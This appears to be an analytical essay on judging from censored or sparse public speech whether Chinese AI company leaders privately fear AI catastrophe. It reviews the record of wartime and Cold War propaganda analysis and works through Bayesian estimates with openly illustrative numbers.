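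The staff contribution is better evidence of what the staff think than of what executives think. The staff put their names to a text conceding that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. People at Zhipu therefore understand the main objection to releasing weights, and executives could ask them about it.

Tse and colleagues say they left loss of control off the list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They refer readers to a companion framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers it, so the omission is not a sign that Zhipu dismisses the risk. How Zhipu handles its next powerful model will be more informative than the document, particularly if the company suspends a release that customers are waiting for.

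### Zhang Peng's signature

In October 2025 Zhang Peng signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Zhang was the only one of the nine companies' chief executives to sign. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, lists a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signatories, but none of those companies' leaders.

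Signing a statement is still speech, but Zhang's signature is hard to explain if he saw no danger. The official line favoured development, no Chinese policy called for a prohibition, and Zhang runs a company founded to build AGI. But he may have wanted goodwill abroad, and he may also have expected the ban to affect Zhipu little, given his modest expectations of superintelligence.

Zhipu's later plan for a "fully self-training" model seems inconsistent with Zhang's support for prohibiting superintelligence, but he could favour a ban that binds everyone and still refuse to stop alone, as several American leaders do. His signature is good evidence that he took the danger seriously in 2025, but much weaker evidence that he thought disaster was likely.

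### How the AI Safety Index scores silence

One of the Index's 37 indicators covers how often, how specifically and how prominently a company and its leaders discuss catastrophic outcomes. A leader who says nothing earns no credit. The indicator is one of ten in its category, and reviewers choose their own weights, so silence doesn't lower a company's score by a fixed amount.

The reviewers' evidence on DeepSeek includes a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to engage with the media without approval. DeepSeek received a D- in the category, as did Mistral, whose chief executive speaks freely and dismisses the danger. The other nine indicators contributed to both grades, but anyone who uses the grade to infer belief will treat an executive under instructions to keep quiet the same as one who has explained at length why he isn't worried.

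A measure of how well companies inform the public should count all silence equally, because the public learns nothing whatever the reason. The reason does matter when inferring belief, because an instruction like DeepSeek's would silence a calm founder as much as a terrified one. Eddie Wu's failure to mention any danger in his superintelligence speech deserves more weight than Liang's silence. Zhang Peng's signature also makes censorship a weaker excuse for the others, since he was still running Zhipu in 2026.

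Changes in the scores are also a poor guide to belief. DeepSeek's score fell from 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 0.47 in the July 2026 edition, and Zhipu's and Alibaba's scores fell too. But the later edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use and had a new panel member, so the drops may not reflect changes at the companies.

### Other reasons for the same conduct

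Regulation pushes Chinese companies towards some kinds of safety work and away from others. They must test for forbidden content before launch, but no binding national rule explicitly addresses frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Chinese company can therefore do a lot of safety work without ever examining loss of control. Its leaders may also see little point in voluntary promises when the government will eventually write the rules. One of the Index's reviewers called this deference "complete passivity", but leaders who defer to the government could still be very worried in private.

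Companies that lack computing power can look as if they are showing restraint. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* praises Zhipu for improving efficiency instead of using "brute-force scaling". Liang told investors that he lacked the resources to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Neither company's smaller models show that its leaders are being careful. A shortage of chips could also explain thin safety testing, because long tests of AI agents need the same machines as training.

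Banks, hospitals and government offices want models that resist attack. Zhipu sells to those sectors, so it would pay for some safeguards whatever its leaders believed about catastrophic risk. Other customers want weights they can download and adapt, which gives a company a reason to publish them even if its leaders are worried about that risk.

Chinese companies also copy foreign rivals. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to its Mythos Preview model, and about four months later Zhipu did something similar with GLM-5.3. Zhipu's leaders may have shared Anthropic's concern, or simply concluded that this is how a leading lab launches a model that can hack. An analyst could more easily tell which explanation is right if Zhipu kept such a restriction after its American rivals had dropped theirs.

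## How accurate readings of censored speech have proved

Nobody has been able to check a reading of Liang Wenfeng or Eddie Wu against what he privately thinks, so the methods described so far have no known error rate. Analysts used similar methods on Nazi, Soviet and Chinese communist texts, and some of their inferences could later be checked against captured files, stolen letters or the next year's events. Their record is better than a sceptic might expect, though much of it comes from analysts who assessed their own inferences.

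### Nazi propaganda and the captured files

During the Second World War, analysts at what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS), which monitored foreign media for the American government, wrote weekly reports inferring Nazi leaders' plans from German broadcasts. One analyst, Alexander George, later checked these inferences against captured German documents, particularly the diaries of the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels. According to an internal FBIS memo, *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology* (1988), George concluded in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959) that 81 percent of the inferences were accurate.

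The analysts inferred the goal behind a broadcast, and from that goal they inferred what German leaders expected, intended or had just suffered. To do this, they had to know German radio's usual patterns. Harold Graves, who had organised the service, explained the idea to Congress in 1944 with a story about a boy who has been in a fight. When his parents ask who won, he says the other boy didn't fight fair, so they know he lost. Similarly, a burst of atrocity stories on German radio might mean that a battle was going badly.

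The CIA's review, *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, shows that the 81 percent covers only the inferences George could score. The figure excludes inferences that were too vague or that the German files didn't address, and these may have been wrong more often. The FBIS memo also doesn't give the number of inferences, so a reader can't calculate a margin of error.

The percentage also doesn't show how hard the questions were. If Germany launched no new offensive in 81 months out of 100, someone who never listened to the radio could also have been right 81 percent of the time by predicting "no offensive" every month.

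Some of the inferences were difficult. In 1943, German propaganda promised revenge on Britain. British analysts assumed that Goebbels wouldn't deliberately mislead his own public about something so important, and concluded that Germany had a new weapon. They also assumed he wouldn't promise revenge more than about three months before he could deliver it, so they could estimate when German leaders expected the weapon to be ready. They were right about the weapon, and the first flying bombs fell on London in June 1944. American analysts did less well with the same propaganda.

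They also did badly before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. Nobody had told them to look for German concern about North Africa, so they kept searching for German views on an invasion across the English Channel or in northern Europe. Someone who searches an executive's speeches only for remarks about extinction could similarly miss concern about other AI risks.

George also wrote that leaders sometimes take a major step without preparing the public for it. The method may miss such a step altogether, because there is no propaganda from which to predict it.

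### Reading Moscow and Beijing

American analysts turned to communist media after the Second World War and had an early success in Korea. On 1 November 1950, about two weeks after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, FBIS analysts inferred from China's unusual propaganda campaign alone that at least 100,000 Chinese troops were in Korea. Other agencies were reporting 18,000 "volunteers". Terrazas (2021) judges the FBIS estimate fairly accurate in *Propanal*, an American army thesis on the history of propaganda analysis.

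Other researchers tried to learn about individual leaders, which is closer to inferring what the executives believe. Leites, Bernaut and Garthoff (1951), in *Politburo Images of Stalin*, noted that little evidence existed to confirm or refute claims about differences within the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership. The members who wrote for Stalin's seventieth birthday in December 1949 all praised him, so the researchers compared the kinds of praise. Malenkov, Molotov and Beria wrote about him more soberly, as a Party leader, while others used more of the language of mass propaganda. The researchers inferred that the more sober writers stood closest to power.

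When Stalin died in 1953, Malenkov, Molotov and Beria did become the leading figures, but by 1957 Khrushchev, whom the researchers had not grouped with them, had defeated all three. The study therefore did well at identifying who mattered in 1949 but poorly at predicting who would win the power struggle. It also couldn't establish whether any of these men admired Stalin. The researchers used praise to infer rank, which is easier than inferring belief, as an analyst of executives wants to do.

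The split between China and the Soviet Union took much longer to confirm. The main account is by Harold Ford, a CIA officer who had argued at the time that the two allies were falling out. As Ford, in *Calling the Sino-Soviet Split*, recounts, analysts found the first differences in the two countries' media in 1952. In a 1953 study they noted that Moscow had responded coolly to Chinese claims that Mao had added to Marxist theory, and suggested that any worsening of relations might show first in disputes over theory. The official estimates, which the intelligence agencies had to agree on jointly, were more cautious:

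| Date | What analysts saw in the press | Official estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Differences over Soviet aid in Korea and China's rank among communist states | Moscow doesn't completely control China |
| 1956 | A Chinese attack on Stalin's mistakes, including his treatment of China | No significant weakening of ties until at least 1960 |
| 1959 | Soviet coolness towards China's communes and Great Leap Forward | Growing difficulties, but no feasible alternative to the alliance |
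| 1960 | Soviet warnings that China might face exclusion from the communist bloc | First, that the alliance would hold for five years; in December, that a genuine resolution was unlikely |

The December estimate changed mainly because of evidence from outside the press. The Soviet Union had abruptly withdrawn its experts from China in July, delegates had quarrelled at communist meetings, and Western intelligence services had obtained copies of the two parties' angry letters. Minutes of a conversation Mao held in September 1956 later showed that he was already bitter about Stalin. The press readers had therefore detected a real conflict years before most officials accepted it.

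Their success is less clear-cut than it looks. According to Nicholas Miller's *The CIA's Analysis into Mao Zedong's Health, Succession, and the Cultural Revolution* (2024), the 1952 study found no sign that Sino-Soviet relations were deteriorating, so it can't count as a prediction of the split. Other experts also saw the disagreements but concluded that the alliance would hold. ChinaTalk's *Heretics in the CIA* quotes the China scholar Allen Whiting, who listed several disagreements in 1955 but thought the criticism came from too far outside the Party's centre to threaten the alliance. Even in May 1962, the diplomat George Kennan expected tensions to ease.

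### The repeated deaths of Mao

The CIA's record on Mao's health was dismal. By Nicholas Miller's account, it had called him dead more than twenty times between the mid-1950s and his actual death in September 1976. Miller's table of declassified reports includes seven strokes, five natural deaths and two assassinations.

Analysts had little evidence beyond the Chinese press, rumours, foreign visitors' impressions and Mao's public appearances. In 1962 they concluded that a serious illness was weakening Mao and that Liu Shaoqi was his most likely successor. That June a briefing for the president described Mao as "already out of the picture". Yet the CIA had rated its own medical evidence "not impressive" in a note buried in the main study.

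Mao dropped out of view again in November 1965. Analysts ignored this at first because he often spent the winter away from Beijing. When he failed to meet important visitors in March, they decided that he had suffered another stroke. They also took the press's extravagant praise of him as preparation for transferring the country's loyalty to a successor. In fact, he was about to launch the Cultural Revolution, in which he purged Liu Shaoqi.

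Analysts could treat almost anything as evidence that Mao was ill. They even counted his interest in swimming, because stroke patients often swim to rebuild their strength. An analyst makes the same mistake by treating both an executive's silence and his cheerfulness as evidence that he is frightened.

The CIA could also be too suspicious. Its analysts dismissed genuine Beijing directives as fakes because the documents came from Taiwan, and they dismissed accurate Soviet information about the new Politburo as disinformation. Both sources had reasons to deceive, but that didn't make the material false. A leak from a rival or a disgruntled investor likewise deserves a check of its contents, separate from any judgment of the source's motives.

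### Chinese threats

Analysts have had more success with China's warnings to other governments, partly because they can compare each warning with many earlier ones. In 1971 China's foreign ministry issued its 496th "serious warning" about American aircraft. Nothing had followed the first 495, so an analyst could safely assume that nothing would follow this one. In December 1978, by contrast, FBIS files showed that China's warnings to Vietnam contained threats it hadn't used since its 1962 war with India. Chinese troops invaded Vietnam two months later.

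In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) found that Beijing issued escalating warnings before its major uses of force in Korea in 1950, on the Indian border in 1962, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. Beijing gave similar warnings during the American build-up in Vietnam in 1965–1968 and over Taiwan in 1991, but did not go on to use force.

The record is much better evidence that China usually warns before it fights than that its warnings are usually followed by fighting. The cases where China warned but didn't use force are also hard to score, because Godwin and Miller think deterrence apparently worked in them. An analyst who expected an attack because of a warning may have understood Beijing's intentions correctly and still been wrong about the outcome.

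Beijing also wanted foreigners to understand these warnings, since an unnoticed threat can't deter anyone. A founder who wants to hide a fear of superintelligence has the opposite aim, so success in reading Chinese threats is weak evidence of how often anyone would detect such a fear.

### The sceptics and Myron Rush's reply

In a 1990 essay, the sinologist Simon Leys compared reading Chinese communist documents to interpreting nonexistent inscriptions written in invisible ink on a blank page. Once a reader treats silence as a message, it is hard to say what would count as a misreading. But the essay praised one such reader, László Ladány, a Jesuit in Hong Kong who had spent decades extracting useful information from the mainland's media.

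Some of the sceptics worked inside the CIA. According to Terrazas, the agency's Office of Current Intelligence accepted conclusions about the nature and direction of propaganda but called any inference beyond that "dangerous" and "hazardous". By this standard, an analyst could report that Alibaba's message on superintelligence was optimistic, but not that Wu himself was optimistic.

The best reply came from Myron Rush, a former FBIS analyst who had written a book on Khrushchev's rise. In *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, Rush describes how he used a small oddity to make claims that further research could contradict. On 3 November 1955, Soviet newspapers printed a telegram in which a New Zealand official, Holyoake, mistakenly addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary", Stalin's old title. Rush asked why Moscow had published the mistake, and guessed that Khrushchev was seeking Stalin's office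 and powers.

If Rush was right, the old title should have been a sensitive subject since Stalin's death, and Khrushchev's own title even more so. He checked and found that Stalin's obituaries hadn't mentioned the old title, and that Soviet newspapers hadn't used it in the two and a half years before the telegram. In May 1955 *Pravda* had also begun to print Khrushchev's title, first secretary, with a capital F. Rush accepted that finding nothing unusual would have made his theory less credible.

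Khrushchev became premier in March 1958, and Rush considered his own predictions largely correct. But Rush was judging his own book, and Khrushchev never took the title of general secretary, so a strict scorer would give Rush only partial credit. Still, events could have disproved Rush's theory, unlike the belief that Mao was ill.

People who interpret the executives' speech can also ask what evidence would count against their own theories. Liang's calm in the leaked investor meeting counted against the theory that he hides serious fear. Anyone who explains that calm as more concealment should say what Liang could have told the investors that would have counted against the theory.

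### Why this record may not carry over

Those analysts mostly studied governments that controlled their media and used them to advance policy. The FBIS memo dates from 1988, when the Soviet press was beginning to print more varied opinions. Its author already worried that the assumption of central control was failing, and that assumption fits a founder's interview even less well.

The FBIS analysts also had far more text to work with than readers of Liang, who has given a couple of long interviews and one talk that leaked. FBIS kept files of communist statements that in some cases went back forty years, and the memo's author thought a large, complete and systematic collection was essential.

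The parents in Graves's story understood the boy because they had presumably heard his excuses before. Outsiders don't know how Liang or Yang Zhilin talks when he is frightened of AI, or whether he ever has been. An analyst has to compare their speech with someone else's, perhaps Sam Altman's, though Altman grew up with different customs and no comparable censor.

Events also settled many of the older questions, such as whether Germany had a new weapon and whether Chinese troops would cross the Vietnamese border. But if Wu thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of escaping human control, that belief may never lead to an observable event. He may also change his mind next year, when the technology has changed, and leave no record of what he thought before.

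George's 81 percent shouldn't be used even as a rough accuracy rate for readings of executives, because it came from trained staff working full time on plentiful, coordinated material. The failure over Mao is in some respects a closer precedent, because it also involved one secretive man, little direct evidence and a theory that could be made to fit whatever he did.

### A check against private messages

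American lawsuits make a better test possible, because courts can force companies to hand over private messages, some of which become public. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI brought out emails among the company's founders. In May 2015, three months after his public warning about superhuman machine intelligence, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. The email fits the public warning, and anyone who had taken Altman's worry as sincere would have some support. (Musk was already known for fearing AI, though, and Altman wanted his help, so even the private message had an audience to please.)

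Another pair of OpenAI statements, one public and one private, matches much less well. In announcing the company in December 2015, the founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. Less than a month later, Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Someone who had read only the announcement would have had no reason to expect this.

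Two hand-picked examples don't give an error rate, and people who study AI already know these emails. A proper check would have to start before the next set of messages came out:

1. Choose the executives and collect everything they have said in public up to a fixed date.
2. Remove the remarks that a Chinese censor or a nervous press office would probably have stopped.
3. Ask analysts for probabilities on each executive's private answers to the five questions inside "worried about AI", from whether AGI is near to whether development should slow down.
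4. When the messages come out, have other people score them without seeing the forecasts, and report how many questions the messages leave unanswered.
5. Compare the analysts with someone who simply believes every public statement, and with someone who ignores the statements and uses the average for all executives.

The last comparison matters because an analyst can be right often without learning anything from what executives say. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. An analyst who always states 80 percent confidence and is right 81 percent of the time averages 0.154. If 81 percent of executives are in fact unworried, someone who reads nothing and gives every executive an 81 percent chance of being unworried also averages 0.154.

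This check would probably be easier than the real task. Removing remarks imitates deletion, but it can't make an American executive say things out of fear of the state. Lawyers also look for messages relevant to a dispute, which may have nothing to do with catastrophe, and executives who expect a lawsuit write less down. Poor results would be more informative than good ones, because if analysts couldn't recover the views of people who speak fairly freely, they would have little reason to trust their readings of Liang.

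No comparable collection of private messages from the heads of Chinese AI companies is public. Chinese civil courts don't offer American-style discovery, which forces each side to hand over its internal documents. An American lawsuit is also less likely to reveal such messages because China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China unless Chinese authorities approve.

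The nearest substitute is the unconfirmed transcript of Liang's investor meeting, which covers only one man. For now, analysts can score their theories about Chinese executives only by using them to predict public events, as Rush did. Someone who thinks Zhipu's leaders seriously fear misuse could write down today how likely the company is to withhold the weights of its next powerful hacking model for more than three months.

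## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Forecasts of what Zhipu will do and claims about what its leaders believe both need probabilities before anyone can score them. "Probably not very worried" may mean 10 percent to one reader and 40 percent to another. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, requires analysts to state the assumptions that take them from a silence or a speech to a conclusion. Others can then dispute those assumptions, though the formula can't improve poor evidence.

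### The claim and the rule

The estimate is the probability that a particular executive thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to warrant slowing down. In the rest of this section, "worried" refers only to executives who think this, including those who would slow down only if their rivals did too. "Unworried" covers everyone else, including a founder who fears misuse but wants to develop AI as fast as possible, and one who thinks AI might become dangerous some day.

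The claim doesn't specify a minimum probability of disaster. Two executives could both estimate it at 5 percent but disagree about whether that is enough reason to slow down.

In its odds form, the rule is:

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 40 percent means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the executive is worried, divided by its probability if the executive is unworried. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. The odds divided by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

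### A founder who says nothing

Suppose an analyst starts at 40 percent for a founder who has never warned about catastrophe in public. The analyst then learns that the founder also said nothing about it in a long private meeting. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| Evidence | Probability if worried | Probability if unworried | Likelihood ratio | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 40 percent |
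| Public silence | 90 percent | 97 percent | 0.93 | 38 percent |
| Then silence in the private meeting | 60 percent | 95 percent | 0.63 | 28 percent |
| The same meeting, if worried founders seeking funds usually keep quiet | 85 percent | 95 percent | 0.89 | 36 percent |

Public silence hardly changes the estimate because nearly all executives are silent in public, whether or not they are worried. Private silence can change it more, but how much depends on a guess about how likely a worried founder is to mention the risk to investors. The last two rows describe the same meeting and differ only in that guess. Liang Wenfeng's leaked talk is hard to interpret for this reason, since he never mentioned danger but was raising money.

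Nobody has measured these likelihoods, such as how often a worried founder keeps quiet. Alexander George's accuracy score for wartime propaganda analysts is not a substitute, because it measures how often a team was right.

A confident conclusion would take more evidence than the one private meeting that analysts of Liang have. Lowering the estimate from 40 percent to 10 percent requires a combined likelihood ratio of one-sixth. That would take about four independent private meetings if worried founders stay silent 60 percent of the time, and about sixteen if they stay silent 85 percent of the time.

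### A founder who gives a warning

The same table shows how much a public warning should change the estimate. If 90 percent of worried founders and 97 percent of unworried founders stay silent, then 10 percent of the worried and 3 percent of the unworried give warnings. The unworried founders who do so don't believe their warnings, or don't believe them strongly enough to want a slowdown. The likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 3, so a warning raises the estimated probability that a founder is worried from 40 to 69 percent.

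That 3 percent is the assumed share of unworried founders who would warn about AI risk for show, and the estimate is very sensitive to it. An analyst who thinks only one in a thousand would do so gets an estimate of 99 percent. At a safety conference full of foreign guests, perhaps 30 percent of worried founders and 20 percent of unworried ones would give a warning, so hearing one there raises the estimate only to 50 percent.

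*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* offers a plausible motive for such displays. Some Chinese experts may comment on safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technical visionaries. According to the paper, this is more likely when their engagement is recent and lacks substance. An executive with foreign customers has the same motive and some additional ones.

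Zhang Peng's signature on the 2025 statement against superintelligence is the nearest real case. Even Dario Amodei didn't sign it, so signing must be rare among worried chief executives too. But rarity alone doesn't weaken the evidence. If 4 percent of worried chief executives would sign and 1 percent of unworried ones, a start of 40 percent becomes 73 percent. If 2 percent of unworried ones would sign for the goodwill, it becomes 57 percent. (These percentages are also invented, and nobody could pin them down to within a point or two.)

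The estimates after a warning and after silence, weighted by how often each occurs, must also average to the starting estimate. With the numbers in the table, 5.8 percent of founders would warn, which raises the estimate to 69 percent, and 94.2 percent would stay silent, which lowers it to 38 percent. The weighted average is 40 percent, the analyst's starting estimate. If a warning would count as evidence of worry, silence has to count at least slightly against it. A reader who raises the estimate both after a warning, because the founder "admitted it", and after silence, because the founder "must be afraid to speak", has made an arithmetic mistake.

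### Where the starting probability comes from

The 40 percent was only an example. No survey has asked Chinese AI executives whether they worry about AI risk, and list experiments in China have mostly estimated hidden opinions of the government. An analyst therefore has to use surveys of other people to estimate what share of the executives are worried.

The closest Chinese data are old, dating from April 2024, before China's internet regulator had published its first AI safety framework. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and about 17 percent thought it could threaten human existence. Thirty-five percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale systems, while 43 percent opposed one.

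More than twice as many students wanted a pause as thought AI might end humanity, and an analyst could defend either figure as a starting point. The pause question is closer to the claim about slowing down, but people can want a pause because of surveillance, which was the AI risk the students most often ranked first. The students may also differ from executives, because the path to running an AI company probably selects for enthusiasm about building AI.

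A recent publication can report older opinions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers collected from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. Only 3 percent named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. The survey was in English, and 8 percent of those who gave a country, about 300 people, worked in China. The 3 percent is a minimum for the share worried about existential risk, because someone can worry most about deepfakes and still think catastrophe likely enough to justify slowing AI development.

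A differently worded question gives a very different number. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, so at least 19 percent agreed with both. Saying that researchers should be concerned is evidently weak evidence that the speaker is worried about AGI.

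Here is what happens to each of these starting points after the two silences in the worked example:

| Starting point | Start | If 60 percent of worried founders stay silent in private | If 85 percent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers whose main worry is existential risk | 3 percent | 2 percent | 3 percent |
| Students who thought AI could threaten human existence | 17 percent | 11 percent | 15 percent |
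| Students who supported a pause | 35 percent | 24 percent | 31 percent |
| The worked example | 40 percent | 28 percent | 36 percent |
| Experts who said researchers should be concerned | 77 percent | 66 percent | 74 percent |

The choice of survey sets the starting point, and it affects the estimate far more than anything the founder did or didn't say. An analyst who reports "about 30 percent" without giving that starting point leaves out most of the reasoning.

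More recent evidence from China is thin. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a professor from China told interviewers that people on Weibo don't think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". This is a reason to start from a lower estimate, but it is one person's impression, and it predates November 2026, when Chinese lab leaders talked openly about self-improving AI.

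Larger expert studies include few people from China. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 specialists in AI risk. Asia as a whole accounted for 8 percent of those whose region is known. Only nine participants worked for frontier AI companies in any country.

Polls of the general public measure public attitudes, not what executives believe. A May 2026 essay in Asterisk cites Stanford's AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful. But the essay argues that many Chinese people remember losing their jobs in the mass layoffs of the 1990s, and that outsiders may mistake their fear for enthusiasm. Someone who fears being left behind may embrace the technology. Executives could have the same fear, which would push them to develop AI faster regardless of how dangerous they thought it was.

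Experts' forecasts of catastrophe can't be used to estimate the share of executives who are worried about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within a five-year period. If experts put that probability at 5 percent, the share of executives who are worried could still be anything from zero to 100 percent.

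### Silence without a censor

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate the other input, the likelihood of silence. It searched the annual reports, AI policies and similar publications of the world's 100 largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk, and found that 32 companies acknowledged none. Eleven of the 100 are mainland Chinese, by the study's list, so even if all eleven were silent, Chinese censorship can't explain the silence of at least 21 of the other 89.

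The figures for AI developers are more useful. Thirteen of the 100 companies make general-purpose models, and three of those, including Alibaba, are Chinese. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination in their documents, but only Alphabet and IBM acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals, which is the danger closest to loss of control. None of the three Chinese developers acknowledged it, and neither did eight of the ten others. Baidu, which the researchers drew at random from a wider group of large companies, didn't acknowledge misalignment either, though its 2025 environmental and social report discussed harmful content and the energy that language models use.

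These results support the guess that public silence is common whether or not an executive is worried. They don't measure how common it is among worried executives, which is the figure the calculation needs. Saeri and colleagues left out most speeches and interviews, and their sample of large listed companies excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A company can also leave misalignment out of its annual report even if its chief executive often talks about it.

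### Three ways to treat a statement

Much of the disagreement about Chinese statements on AI risk comes from the different likelihoods people would put into the formula, though they often seem to be arguing about China in general.

One approach is to take statements largely at face value. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, does roughly this in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects remarks by Chinese officials and scholars as evidence that they want to coordinate on AI. One example is Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", a blatant danger that people ignore. Wasil and Durgin, cited by Zhang and colleagues, made a similar compilation and found American and Chinese leaders expressing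 concern about intelligence explosions and loss of control.

Official speeches are better evidence of a willingness to negotiate than of private fear, so MIRI's approach of reading them at face value suits its memo, which quotes no company heads, better than it would suit a study of executives. Taking an executive's warning at face value amounts to assuming that worried executives are far more likely than unworried ones to give any warning at all, perhaps ten times as likely.

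Other readers discount the statements, and those who discount them completely are using a likelihood ratio of 1. Some think the speakers are performing. Others think the speakers mean something different by "safety", and the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Speakers may perform in private too. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* warns that the people the visitors met were "doing their best to make a favorable impression".

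The remaining approach is to credit only what goes beyond the official line. Repeating Xi Jinping on human control gets a ratio of 1, and calling for a slowdown that Beijing hasn't endorsed gets more. Starting again from 40 percent, with invented ratios, the three approaches give:

| Approach | "AI must stay under human control" | "All the leading labs should slow down" |
|---|---|---|
| Face value (ratio of 10 for both) | 87 percent | 87 percent |
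| Complete discount (ratio of 1 for both) | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| Credit only the excess (ratios of 1 and 3.3) | 40 percent | 69 percent |

Someone who dismisses every Chinese warning as theatre can't also cite a lack of warnings as evidence that Chinese executives don't care. Dismissing the warnings completely assumes that worried and unworried executives are equally likely to warn, which means they are also equally likely to stay silent. The theory that the warnings are all meant for foreigners also doesn't fit the scientists well, because *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad.

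Counting only what an executive says beyond the official line is the best default, but it can mislead if applied mechanically. It misses a founder who is frightened but waits until officials have raised the risk, then says exactly what the official line allows. It also depends on knowing how early that line formed. MIRI's memo quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, telling the Security Council in July 2023 that AI mustn't become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. A founder who used similar words that autumn had an official precedent, though it came from a diplomat rather than Xi.

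The same test applies to reassurance. Officials now say publicly that AI might escape human control, so an executive who volunteers that it won't is being more reassuring than the official line. That is better evidence that the executive is privately unworried than years of silence would be.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds information to the pieces before it. Suppose the founder in the example gave ten public talks and never mentioned catastrophe. Treating each silence as independent evidence with a ratio of 0.93 would lower the estimate from 40 percent to 24 percent. But if the press office has a rule against the subject, the ten silences reflect one decision, and the estimate should fall only to about 38 percent.

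The error is larger with warnings. If three newspapers report the same warning and the analyst counts it three times, the estimate rises from 69 percent to 96 percent.

The twelve signals listed in MIRI's memo come from far fewer independent sources, which a reader counting entries could easily miss. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of the entries, for a Security Council briefing, two open letters, an interview, a panel and his role at China's AI safety institute. He is plainly worried, and repetition over several years is some evidence that he means it, but it is no evidence about what anyone else believes. Several other entries come from a single government, whose officials coordinate what they say.

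The remedy is to judge each new item in light of those already counted. For the private meeting, the analyst should ask how likely a worried founder *who has already kept silent in public* is to stay silent there too. The answer is probably higher than for worried founders in general, because caution, temperament and the need for money carry over from one setting to the other. This is a further reason to take the 85 percent version of the example seriously. If the analyst can't say how two items are related, it is safer to use only the stronger one.

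### Reporting the result

A single figure such as 28 percent suggests a precision that none of the inputs has. A usable report needs four things, and for the silent founder it might look like this:

- **Claim:** As of December 2026, this founder thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to warrant slowing down.
- **Range:** 10 to 35 percent, from starting points between 17 and 40 percent and a 60 to 85 percent chance that a worried founder would stay silent in the meeting.
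- **Strongest contrary reading:** The founder is frightened but was asking investors for money and knew that people might leak the talk.
- **What would change it:** A warning to colleagues when no money was at stake, or the suspension of a finished model that customers were waiting for.

The range shows how much the estimate changes when the analyst varies the guesses within reason. It isn't a statistical confidence interval. Another analyst who disagrees with the guesses can replace them. The claim needs a date because both the technology and the founder's views can change.

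The contrary reading should be one an informed opponent would put forward. "He may be lying" is too vague to be useful, but an analyst can test "He was raising money" by looking for remarks the same founder made when he wasn't fundraising.

Analysts should decide in advance which events would change their estimate, and roughly by how much. If a worried founder would be five times as likely as an unworried one to warn colleagues privately, hearing of such a warning would raise the probability that the founder is worried from 28 percent to 66 percent. Writing this down makes it harder to explain the warning away later, or to treat its absence as further evidence of concealment.

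Some ranges will be too wide to use. An analyst who accepted every starting point from 3 to 77 percent would have to report a range of roughly 2 to 74 percent for this founder, and should then say that the evidence doesn't settle the question.
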